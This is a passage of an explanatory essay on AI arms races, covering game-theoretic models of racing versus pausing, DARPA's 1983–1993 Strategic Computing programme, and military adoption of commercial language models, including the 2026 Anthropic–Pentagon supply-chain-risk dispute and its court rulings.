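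Loss of control would harm the winner as well as the loser, and whether it happens might depend on the least cautious developer. A country that speeds up to avoid being overtaken may therefore increase the other two dangers.

### The best reply from those who favour racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a large lead would make AI safer. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that a country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of its lead by giving more time to alignment, and could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

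The formula s = Δ/e supports him. With an enmity of 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%, as halving the enmity would. But if the leader doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 in a way that also doubles its rival's enmity, from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.4. And if both countries speed up equally, the lead does not grow.

Rendall and colleagues question the later steps. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to either intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or disarm China without unacceptable losses. The United States would also have to want such rules, and they find little concern for alignment in the Trump administration. An American monopoly might also help a would-be dictator at home.

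A simpler argument for racing is that the rival will race whatever anyone else does. If so, most of the dangers exist whether or not a country joins the race, and holding back adds the danger of being dominated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

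The effect of American restraint therefore depends on China's reaction coefficient. Rendall and colleagues think China's public statements and behaviour leave it far from clear that the country is racing now, but a secret programme would be harder to see.

### A model in which self-interest leads to a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two self-interested states would stop racing towards superintelligence. They are answering critics such as the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a halt by one country would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to a superintelligence plan from the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, backed by more than $53 billion. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

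The players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses to race or to pause. A state's safety level is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, so there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues base that figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state gets 1 from its own safe victory and 1 − W from its rival's, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe.

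Luck also affects who wins. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. A larger σ makes the lead matter less. A state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in relative speed and gives up 0.15 in safety.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, for an expected value of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but each victory is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C on average, so the state gains by racing only if C is below about 1.6. If its rival is already racing, a state loses much more by pausing, and would do so only if C were above about 8.9.

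More generally, let q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is the safety level of a racing state. A state pauses in response to a pause if

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × q − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × q − 1

Combining these thresholds for the two states gives four possible "worlds". The examples use W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

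| World | Stable outcome | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of losing outweighs fear of catastrophe | States level, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each would pause only if the other did | States level, C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | The frontrunner would pause alone, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake | Lead of 0.2, C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
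| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both would pause if the other did, and at least one would pause regardless | States level, C above 8.9; or lead of 0.2, C above 3.6 |

In the Subversion example, if the frontrunner is cautious, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. A lead can therefore give the frontrunner a reason to be careful without giving the laggard one.

A smaller prize makes a pause easier to agree on. If the prize, W, falls to 0.7 while neither state is ahead, the thresholds fall from 1.6 to 0.8 and from 8.9 to 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

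Roussel and colleagues add a cost of catastrophe to the 2013 model. Raising this cost has the same effect as lowering enmity, because a state with a winner's advantage W and a catastrophe cost C has the same preferences as a team with enmity W/(1 + C). With W = 1, for example, raising C from 0 to 1 is equivalent to cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5. Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain two rivals as effectively as goodwill, even if they dislike each other as much as before.

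The assumed risk matters as much. If racing carried a 50% chance of catastrophe instead of 15%, two evenly matched states would keep to a joint pause even if they considered catastrophe no worse than total defeat (C = 0). But neither would pause alone, because a racing rival would be almost certain to win. This is close to the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

The word "pause" is misleading, however, because even when both states pause in the payoff formula, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, and that superintelligence is always safe. The model therefore shows when states would prefer careful to hasty development. It gives less support to a permanent ban, or to a pause that might end before anyone had solved the safety problem.

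Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the harm that losing control would cause. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it shows growing concern but not how much advantage any government would give up. Rendall and colleagues describe a more recent American policy of removing regulatory barriers to win the race.

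### What the models leave out

In the moratorium model, a state can pause just by deciding to, but a real government would have to make companies stop, and some of those companies lobby for a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms as the players, and research by any firm adds to a shared risk of disaster. It also includes a delay between when a firm develops a capability and when outsiders can observe it. With such a delay, an inspector who tested only released models could miss a violation until the violator was well ahead.

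Governments are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration also competes for votes every four years. Voters may quickly punish it for falling behind China, but it would get no credit for helping to prevent a catastrophe. The model also has each state choose only once and ends when one builds superintelligence, but states could change their minds, and the loser might still build an unsafe system of its own.

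Verification is harder than it appears from the payoff tables. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without learning secrets that would weaken the country they inspect. Katzke and Futerman expect any treaty covering AI in general to fail because of this problem, since civilian and military uses look alike and both are becoming widespread.

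They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because building it would currently require enormous data centres that other countries could see. But companies also use large data centres to train commercial models, so a satellite image would not show which kind of system was inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms and hardware will eventually make such sites unnecessary, which would leave inspectors with even less to look for. Katzke and Futerman would put autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare under separate agreements.

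## How military programmes push towards general AI

An arms race can speed up general AI only if militaries want something narrow systems cannot do, or pay for research that is useful well beyond the weapon.

The argument that military programmes push towards general AI is more than forty years old. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, published *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan for machines that could see, understand speech and reason. To explain why the military needed such machines, the plan described a radar that had failed in a recent war. The radar tracked aircraft automatically and was designed to handle evasive manoeuvres and decoys. But the enemy owned the same radar and found a way to defeat it. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and split up in four directions as they came over the horizon,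 and the radar jittered around the centre of the group until it lost all four.

The solution was simple, but the soldiers operating the radar could not add it to the software. Engineers at home had to recreate the attack, write and test new code, and fly it out to the radar sites. This took several days, even as an emergency. DARPA concluded that war placed far heavier demands on computers than civilian life did, because military systems had to cope with uncertainty and too much information while lives were at stake.

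### What a battlefield demands

Jamming is the most immediate reason to give a weapon more autonomy. If the enemy blocks the radio signal between a drone and its pilot, the drone has to finish the attack alone or fail. According to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024), Ukraine's former commander-in-chief considered Russia's Lancet drone, which can track its own target, particularly hard to defend against.

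Jamming creates a need for autonomy, but a better narrow system is usually enough. Keeping a vehicle in view does not take general intelligence, and even finding a target can be a narrow task. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and crashes into a target when it finds one. It hunts for radars whose exact locations are unknown at launch, and it was in use before today's language models existed.

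When opponents adapt, military systems need faster updates. DARPA hoped to meet this need with expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge as rules, because people could change the rules quickly when the enemy changed tactics. A modern army might instead retrain an image-recognition model on last week's drone video. Either approach would have helped with the radar. A more general system would be worth having if the machine had to work out the enemy's trick during the attack, before an engineer could update it.

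Unfamiliar situations are a stronger reason to want general intelligence. A model trained on pictures of ordinary tanks may fail to recognise them when crews add improvised metal cages, whereas a soldier seeing a caged tank for the first time can recognise it and guess what the cage is for. Training the model on pictures of caged tanks would solve that problem but not prepare it for the next surprise. Commanders can avoid some of these failures by leaving such decisions to people, or by using autonomous weapons only where surprises are rare, such as against missiles approaching a ship at sea. DARPA's hardest case was defence against nuclear missiles, where people would have too little time to decide and events would be too unpredictable for a fixed program.

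Commanders also want to connect their sensors, weapons and headquarters. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senators that he wanted AI for surveillance and targeting and was "integrating it at every potential echelon", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Much of this work is basic infrastructure. To send a drone's sighting to an artillery battery, engineers need compatible data formats and a reliable network, and a separate narrow program can handle each step.

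Staff work involves a wider range of tasks than operating a weapon. Officers read conflicting reports, compare plans, check whether fuel will arrive in time and explain the options to a commander. According to the 1983 plan, this work took large staffs, and existing computers gave them little help. A general-purpose model can assist with nearly all of these tasks, so military demand for general AI is probably strongest in headquarters rather than in weapons. But an army does not have to develop such a model if a company already sells one.

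### Would general AI come from robots?

Tomasik thought AGI might first emerge in robotics. He argued that a smart robot would have more need of a wide range of human-like mental abilities than Facebook's image classifier or Google's search engine.

Tomasik quoted the physicist Mark Gubrud on the military race to build robots. Gubrud considered killer robots the most prominent and fastest-moving part of a global technological arms race, and warned that robotic armies, controlled by AI too complex for anyone to understand, would eventually confront each other. The quoted passage is about the danger of war, and the claim that general AI might emerge from robots is Tomasik's own.

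So far the most general systems have come from commercial laboratories, which trained language models on enormous amounts of text. The models learned to write, program, translate and answer questions across many subjects without having a body. Text was more practical than robotics because people had already written down much of what they knew. A computer could also process text far faster than a robot could gather experience, since a robot has to move around and sometimes wait for people to clean up after its mistakes.

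Tomasik may still be right that a capable robot needs general intelligence, even if that intelligence did not first appear in robotics. Engineers can now adapt a model trained on text and images to control a machine. In that case, general AI leads to better military robots, rather than the reverse. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, described a similar flow of technology in its January 2026 AI strategy, which called military AI a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation".

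### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA's 1983 plan led to a ten-year attempt to do what Tomasik later expected of governments. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) reconstructs the attempt's history from interviews and documents. DARPA commissioned the work but withdrew its funding before they finished, and they never got full access to DARPA's records.

The programme's managers imagined computers that could run ten billion instructions a second and see, hear, speak and think like people. They drew the work as a pyramid. Research tools and networks formed the base, followed by microchips, new kinds of computer, and then AI abilities such as vision, speech and planning. Each layer was supposed to support the one above it. At the top were three military applications, which Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* matches to the services they were meant to attract:

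- a robotic vehicle for the Army
- a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, to help aircrew handle information and decisions
- battle-management software for the Navy

DARPA planned to spend $50 million in the first financial year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third, and expected to need about $600 million over five years. By 1993 it had spent just over $1 billion.

The computer scientists already wanted to build general machine intelligence, and the military applications were partly a way to raise money for it. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop the underlying technology and see what it made possible. His boss, Robert Cooper, thought Congress and the armed services would pay only for products they could picture. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA had to "invent uses for intelligent machines", much as early electricity companies had to find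 customers.

Foreign competition also helped bring about the biggest military AI programme of its time. President Reagan was increasing defence spending to challenge the Soviet Union, while Japan, an American ally, had announced the Fifth Generation, a programme to build AI computers. Many members of Congress found the Japanese programme more alarming than the Soviet threat, so a purely military account of the arms race would miss one of the main reasons for the American programme.

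DARPA never got the machine intelligence it had promised. It cancelled the robotic vehicle and ended the pilot's associate before it was complete, although some of its components were useful. The Navy did receive two expert systems for planning and analysis. Another piece of software, DART, helped plan the movement of supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and its admirers claimed that this alone repaid everything the programme had spent on AI.

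Results tended to be worse for more general goals. Engineers could write expert systems for particular jobs, but could not combine the techniques into one system that worked across many. Computer vision also fell short, so the robotic vehicle could not reliably identify what was in front of it. Speech recognition and language processing, however, met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. Language was already proving easier for computers than acting in the physical world, although no system from that period resembled a modern language model.

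As the ambitions for AI faded, DARPA's managers put more effort into fast computers. They helped prove that machines with many processors working in parallel, such as Thinking Machines' Connection Machine, were practical. But programmers found these computers difficult to use, and in 1993 congressional auditors criticised DARPA for emphasising hardware while the software remained primitive. Strategic Computing ended that June with little notice, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the following year.

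Some of the work lasted. DARPA's successor programme in high-performance computing took over the research on parallel machines, and Carnegie Mellon University continued to develop its self-driving test vehicles. MOSIS, a service that predated the programme but also received funding from it, let university researchers get their own chip designs made, which helped train a generation of engineers. After the attempt at integrated intelligence failed, AI researchers spent much of the next few decades working on problems such as vision, speech and planning separately.

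This history gives only limited support to the idea that military money speeds up AGI. It fits the idea in that the most lasting contributions were general tools and skills rather than weapons. Today's frontier models also depend on thousands of processors working in parallel, but their chips descend largely from graphics processors for video games, so DARPA deserves only part of the credit. The programme's failure also doesn't show that a military project would fail now. Researchers in the 1980s had far less computing power and relied heavily on hand-written rules, a method that did not scale even with more money. A government that copied a method already known to work might do much better.

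### When public research draws in private money

DARPA later tried offering prizes. In 2004 it held the Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, to encourage technology that the armed forces could use. According to DARPA, no entry finished the route. A Stanford University car won a second race the next year, and Sebastian Thrun, who led the team, went on to start Google's self-driving car project. A cheap military competition had helped to create a civilian industry, and companies then paid for most of the development. But the self-driving car was not a step towards a machine that could do most intellectual work.

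*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by the economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, examines whether public defence research generally encourages companies to do more research of their own. Companies might instead do less if the government pays for projects they would have funded anyway, or if defence contractors hire scientists whom civilian firms needed.

Comparing public and private spending cannot settle the question, because governments may put money into industries that are already growing. The economists used data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French firms. They looked at how changes in a country's total defence research budget affected each industry, based on the share of the budget it usually received. If a country expands its defence research, an aerospace industry that normally gets much of the money will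 gain more than food processing, even if its commercial prospects have not changed.

One study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by roughly 5%. It also found some effect on private research in the same industry abroad. On average, then, defence research adds to private research spending rather than replacing it.

Applying that percentage directly to frontier AI would be a mistake. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $2 billion. An extra $100 million of public money is a 10% increase, and the estimate implies that companies will spend about 5% more, which is also $100 million. If companies were spending $100 billion instead, the same calculation would imply that the extra $100 million of public money attracts $5 billion. That is hard to believe, especially if chips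 and electricity are already limiting what companies can build. The study is good evidence that military research can speed up civilian work, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in a field where private money dominates.

### Governments that want AGI itself

A state could also fund AGI directly instead of developing it through weapons programmes. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but has no power to create or fund programmes, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to acquire AGI. The comparison suggested a large national effort under government direction, as Tomasik had expected.

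Congress took a much smaller step. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill, Rounds (2025), *S. 2604*, that would have required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. A version that gave the committee a less specific name became law in December as part of the annual defence authorisation act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the Pentagon to form, by 1 April 2026, an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

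The committee prepares for AGI but does not build it. It has to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether rivals are pursuing it, and plan how the Pentagon would adopt, control and defend against it. The plan must cover how people could override such systems. The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee ends that December. The law does not define AGI, as Lawfare points out, so members could disagree about what they are preparing for.

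Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had created the committee or that it had met. The Pentagon did not have to announce either, so both may have happened without public notice. But the law provided no dedicated staff or budget and required only quarterly meetings, so a committee that started late might meet just three or four times before its report was due. In March, Senator Jim Banks had sent a letter asking for a briefing on the plans. His office presented the letter as a matter of competition with China in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.–China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

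An advisory committee could affect the race without spending anything on research. If its report convinces officials that China is making an all-out attempt to build AGI, they may demand an American programme in response. If the committee finds little evidence of such an attempt, its report could weaken the case for racing.

Official names no longer reliably show who is working on AGI. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, the administration had begun to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, helps lead the group, but the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes it as a body that will study risks and report within 120 days, not a laboratory. The Pentagon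 also has a Super Intelligence Office, which Soldier Systems (2026) says works to get AI tools to soldiers quickly.

The military case for AGI depends partly on what AGI could do against nuclear weapons. In the RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to destroy nearly every weapon at once without having tested the plan under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep control systems off computer networks. If he is right, the military benefit of winning the race is smaller than supporters of the race think. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, emphasises that governments act on what they believe. A leader who wrongly expected AGI to defeat a nuclear deterrent could still fund a crash programme, or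 attack a rival's.

For now, the Pentagon may do more to speed up AGI through politics than through its own research. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, who in September 2026 rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament". He wanted to use the commercial lead of the American laboratories. If arguments like his prevent rules on those laboratories, military rivalry could speed up AGI even if the Pentagon invents nothing itself. The rivalry could also make AGI less safe. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's January strategy as accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the racing models, a team that reasons this way trades safety for speed.

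### Secrecy as a brake

Military interest could also slow AI down if, as Tomasik noted, rivals stop sharing what they learn. Suppose two laboratories each make ten useful discoveries a year, with four in common. Each has sixteen discoveries to build on if they publish everything, but ten if they keep everything secret. Military funding would have to make each laboratory 60% more productive to make up for the loss.

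Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect this kind of secrecy to spread as autonomous weapons become more valuable. Governments that are ahead will want to keep their advantage in experts, data and chips. They may restrict exports, review papers before publication and remove sensitive details, or allow researchers to see only part of a project. They may also monitor scientists and discourage them from working with foreigners. According to the paper, China has already drawn major universities into weapons programmes.

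This is a forecast, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not welcome the result. They want to protect open research, and they advise governments to regulate work on weapons and military datasets while leaving basic AI research alone. They also argue that universities and companies should state publicly how much military work they will accept. Someone who wants AGI to arrive later might see a benefit in the restrictions that Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear.

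American law already creates some pressure towards secrecy. The 2026 defence act requires the National Security Agency to develop guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage, according to Lawfare. It also requires security standards for the Pentagon's AI contractors. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress told officials to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Tighter security need not stop scientists from publishing, but the instruction shows that legislators see a trade-off between security and the pace of development.

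Military secrecy would probably affect AGI less now than when Tomasik wrote. Leading companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so military classification would hide less that rivals could otherwise have read. Secrecy also limits how much defence research can help civilian technology. DARPA planned for Strategic Computing's results to spread quickly to universities and industry, and MOSIS was useful because researchers outside the military could use it. A classified programme might produce a better weapon without doing much to advance research elsewhere.

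A slowdown caused by secrecy would not necessarily make AGI safer. If secrecy delayed safety research as much as capabilities research, developers would have more time but would learn less from one another. The result could be worse if companies already kept their methods for building more powerful systems secret but were still willing to publish safety findings. Military rules that stopped them from publishing would then make it harder for developers to learn how to control their systems, without making the capabilities research any more secret than it already was.

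## How general-purpose models became military systems

When DARPA planned Strategic Computing in 1983, it expected military research to produce intelligent machines that industry would later adopt. Instead, today's general-purpose models have mostly come from companies, which train them to sell to programmers, banks and office workers. Armed forces adapt them afterwards.

### From a commercial product to a classified network

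Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, is the best-documented case because a lawsuit put much of its history on the public record. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Anthropic first trained Claude for the civilian market. A law firm might pay for it to summarise contracts, and the same ability lets it summarise intelligence reports. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024.

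The next step was a government version. Commercial models refuse some requests that officials may have good reason to make, as the ordinary commercial Claude did in 2025 at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. By January 2026 its usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

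A language model has no access to an army's maps or reports until a contractor connects it to them. Palantir, whose software links intelligence databases, and Amazon's cloud business began offering Anthropic's model Claude to defence agencies in November 2024. If an analyst asks about activity near a bridge, the contractor's software finds the reports that the analyst has permission to read and passes them to the model, which writes a summary. If the analyst then asks which of several bridges matters most to the enemy's supplies, the model and the software together serve as a decision-support system, although Anthropic did not train the model to find targets.

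The last step was permission to handle classified information, and Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On a classified network, the model runs on computers that the government or its contractors control, and its developer can no longer see what users do. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring system cannot block requests. According to the district court, the limits on military use were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

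News reports suggest that the US military has used Claude in major operations. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, mentions the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war. Neither account explains what the model did, and "support" could mean summarising reports for a planner or choosing what to bomb.

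### The other American laboratories

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements with the same maximum that summer, though the companies could end up with much less.

Microsoft has mainly supplied the computers and networks. In 2024 it put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud service, disconnected from the public internet, for American intelligence agencies. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, a platform the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to bring AI tools to its whole workforce. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX (which had merged with xAI) and several other companies for work on classified networks.

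Because the Pentagon has several suppliers, it can replace a laboratory that refuses to allow a particular use. Suppliers are tempted to drop restrictions on use, much as teams in the racing models give up safety to win. The comparison is limited because dropping a restriction may gain a laboratory a customer but will not necessarily make its next model ready any sooner.

### Chinese military use

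China's armed forces can adopt a general-purpose model without its developer's help if the developer has published the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then download the model, retrain it on their own documents and run it on a closed network.

In November 2024 the Reuters journalists James Pomfret and Jessie Pang described a Chinese research paper about ChatBIT, a model for gathering and processing military intelligence. The model's developers, some from the PLA's leading research academy, had built it by adapting an early version of the American company Meta's Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to stop them.

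Chinese institutions have since turned to DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that also publishes its model weights. Reuters reported in October 2025 finding about a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek. The state arms manufacturer Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, work that they said would take human planners 48 hours.

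These documents are better evidence of interest than of use. A procurement notice lists what a unit wants to buy, and a manufacturer at an arms fair has an incentive to overstate what its products can do. The Xi'an researchers' claim is about speed, but a planner would also need to know how many of the 10,000 assessments were right. Still, the evidence fits the American pattern, in which an army starts with a commercial model and adds its own data. It also shows that military rivals can use the same civilian research, including each other's.

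### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the company to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

For three months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. His objection to mass surveillance was more about the law, because he thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate. For example, software could combine millions of scattered records, each lawful to hold, into detailed profiles of people's lives.

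Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had ordered in January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing all lawful uses. No American law bans autonomous weapons as such, so agreeing to the clause would have left the decision about them to the Pentagon. Hegseth's side argued that elected governments, not suppliers, decide how an army fights. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, made the practical argument that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

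Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as indispensable rather than dangerous and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

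Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, and in early March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said its contract relied on existing law and policy to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons.

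Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in their personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The table compares the results.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
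| Court | Federal district court, one judge | Federal appeals court, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Struck down this designation and blocked the wider bans | Left the other designation in force for Pentagon work |

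In California, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also held that it had denied the company a fair hearing, and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority and acted arbitrarily. The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. It relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door once the military had installed it. The government later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left officials' distrust of the company as the remaining justification.

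Lin compared that explanation with how the officials had behaved. Just after the ban, the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic and told the company that they were "very close". Lin said the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not use a designation meant for security threats to punish one. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that Anthropic lost one claim, which alleged that the president had violated the separation of powers.

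The appeals court in Washington had signalled a different view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Clearinghouse's summary of the order, the court weighed one company's financial loss against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

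Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. He reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had already stopped government users from completing some tasks. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude would "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He did not think that Anthropic meant any harm, but he read the law as applying to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motive.

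Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to protect government systems against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

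The two courts agree on more than their results suggest. The majority in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Lin found that the government had retaliated for speech, whereas Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

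They also give different weight to the company's influence over its model. Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of Claude on a classified network, but it decides how to train the next version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that this influence, along with the possibility of software updates, was enough for the majority. The Pentagon could test an update before installing it, although no test of any supplier's model would cover every situation in a war. The evidence of past refusals is also thin. The best-known case, at the public health agency, involved the commercial version, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved it.

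On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

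That day Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk, because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This refusal is much broader than the one in Lin's account, in which Anthropic would not allow two uses.

### Comparing the money

In May 2026 Anthropic put its revenue at a run rate of more than $47 billion. A run rate takes a company's recent revenue and assumes that it will continue for a year. The Pentagon agreement's ceiling of $200 million is about 0.4% of that figure:

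$200 million ÷ $47,000 million ≈ 0.0043

Even this overstates the Pentagon's importance as a customer. The agreement covers two years, so the Pentagon could have paid at most $100 million in an average year, or about 0.2% of the run rate. Anthropic has also grown since May. Its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, according to the newsletter post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by thezvi. At that pace, its annual revenue would be $67 billion, and $100 million would be 0.15% of that.

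Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is almost $50 million a day, so the whole $200 million would have paid for about four days of this spending.

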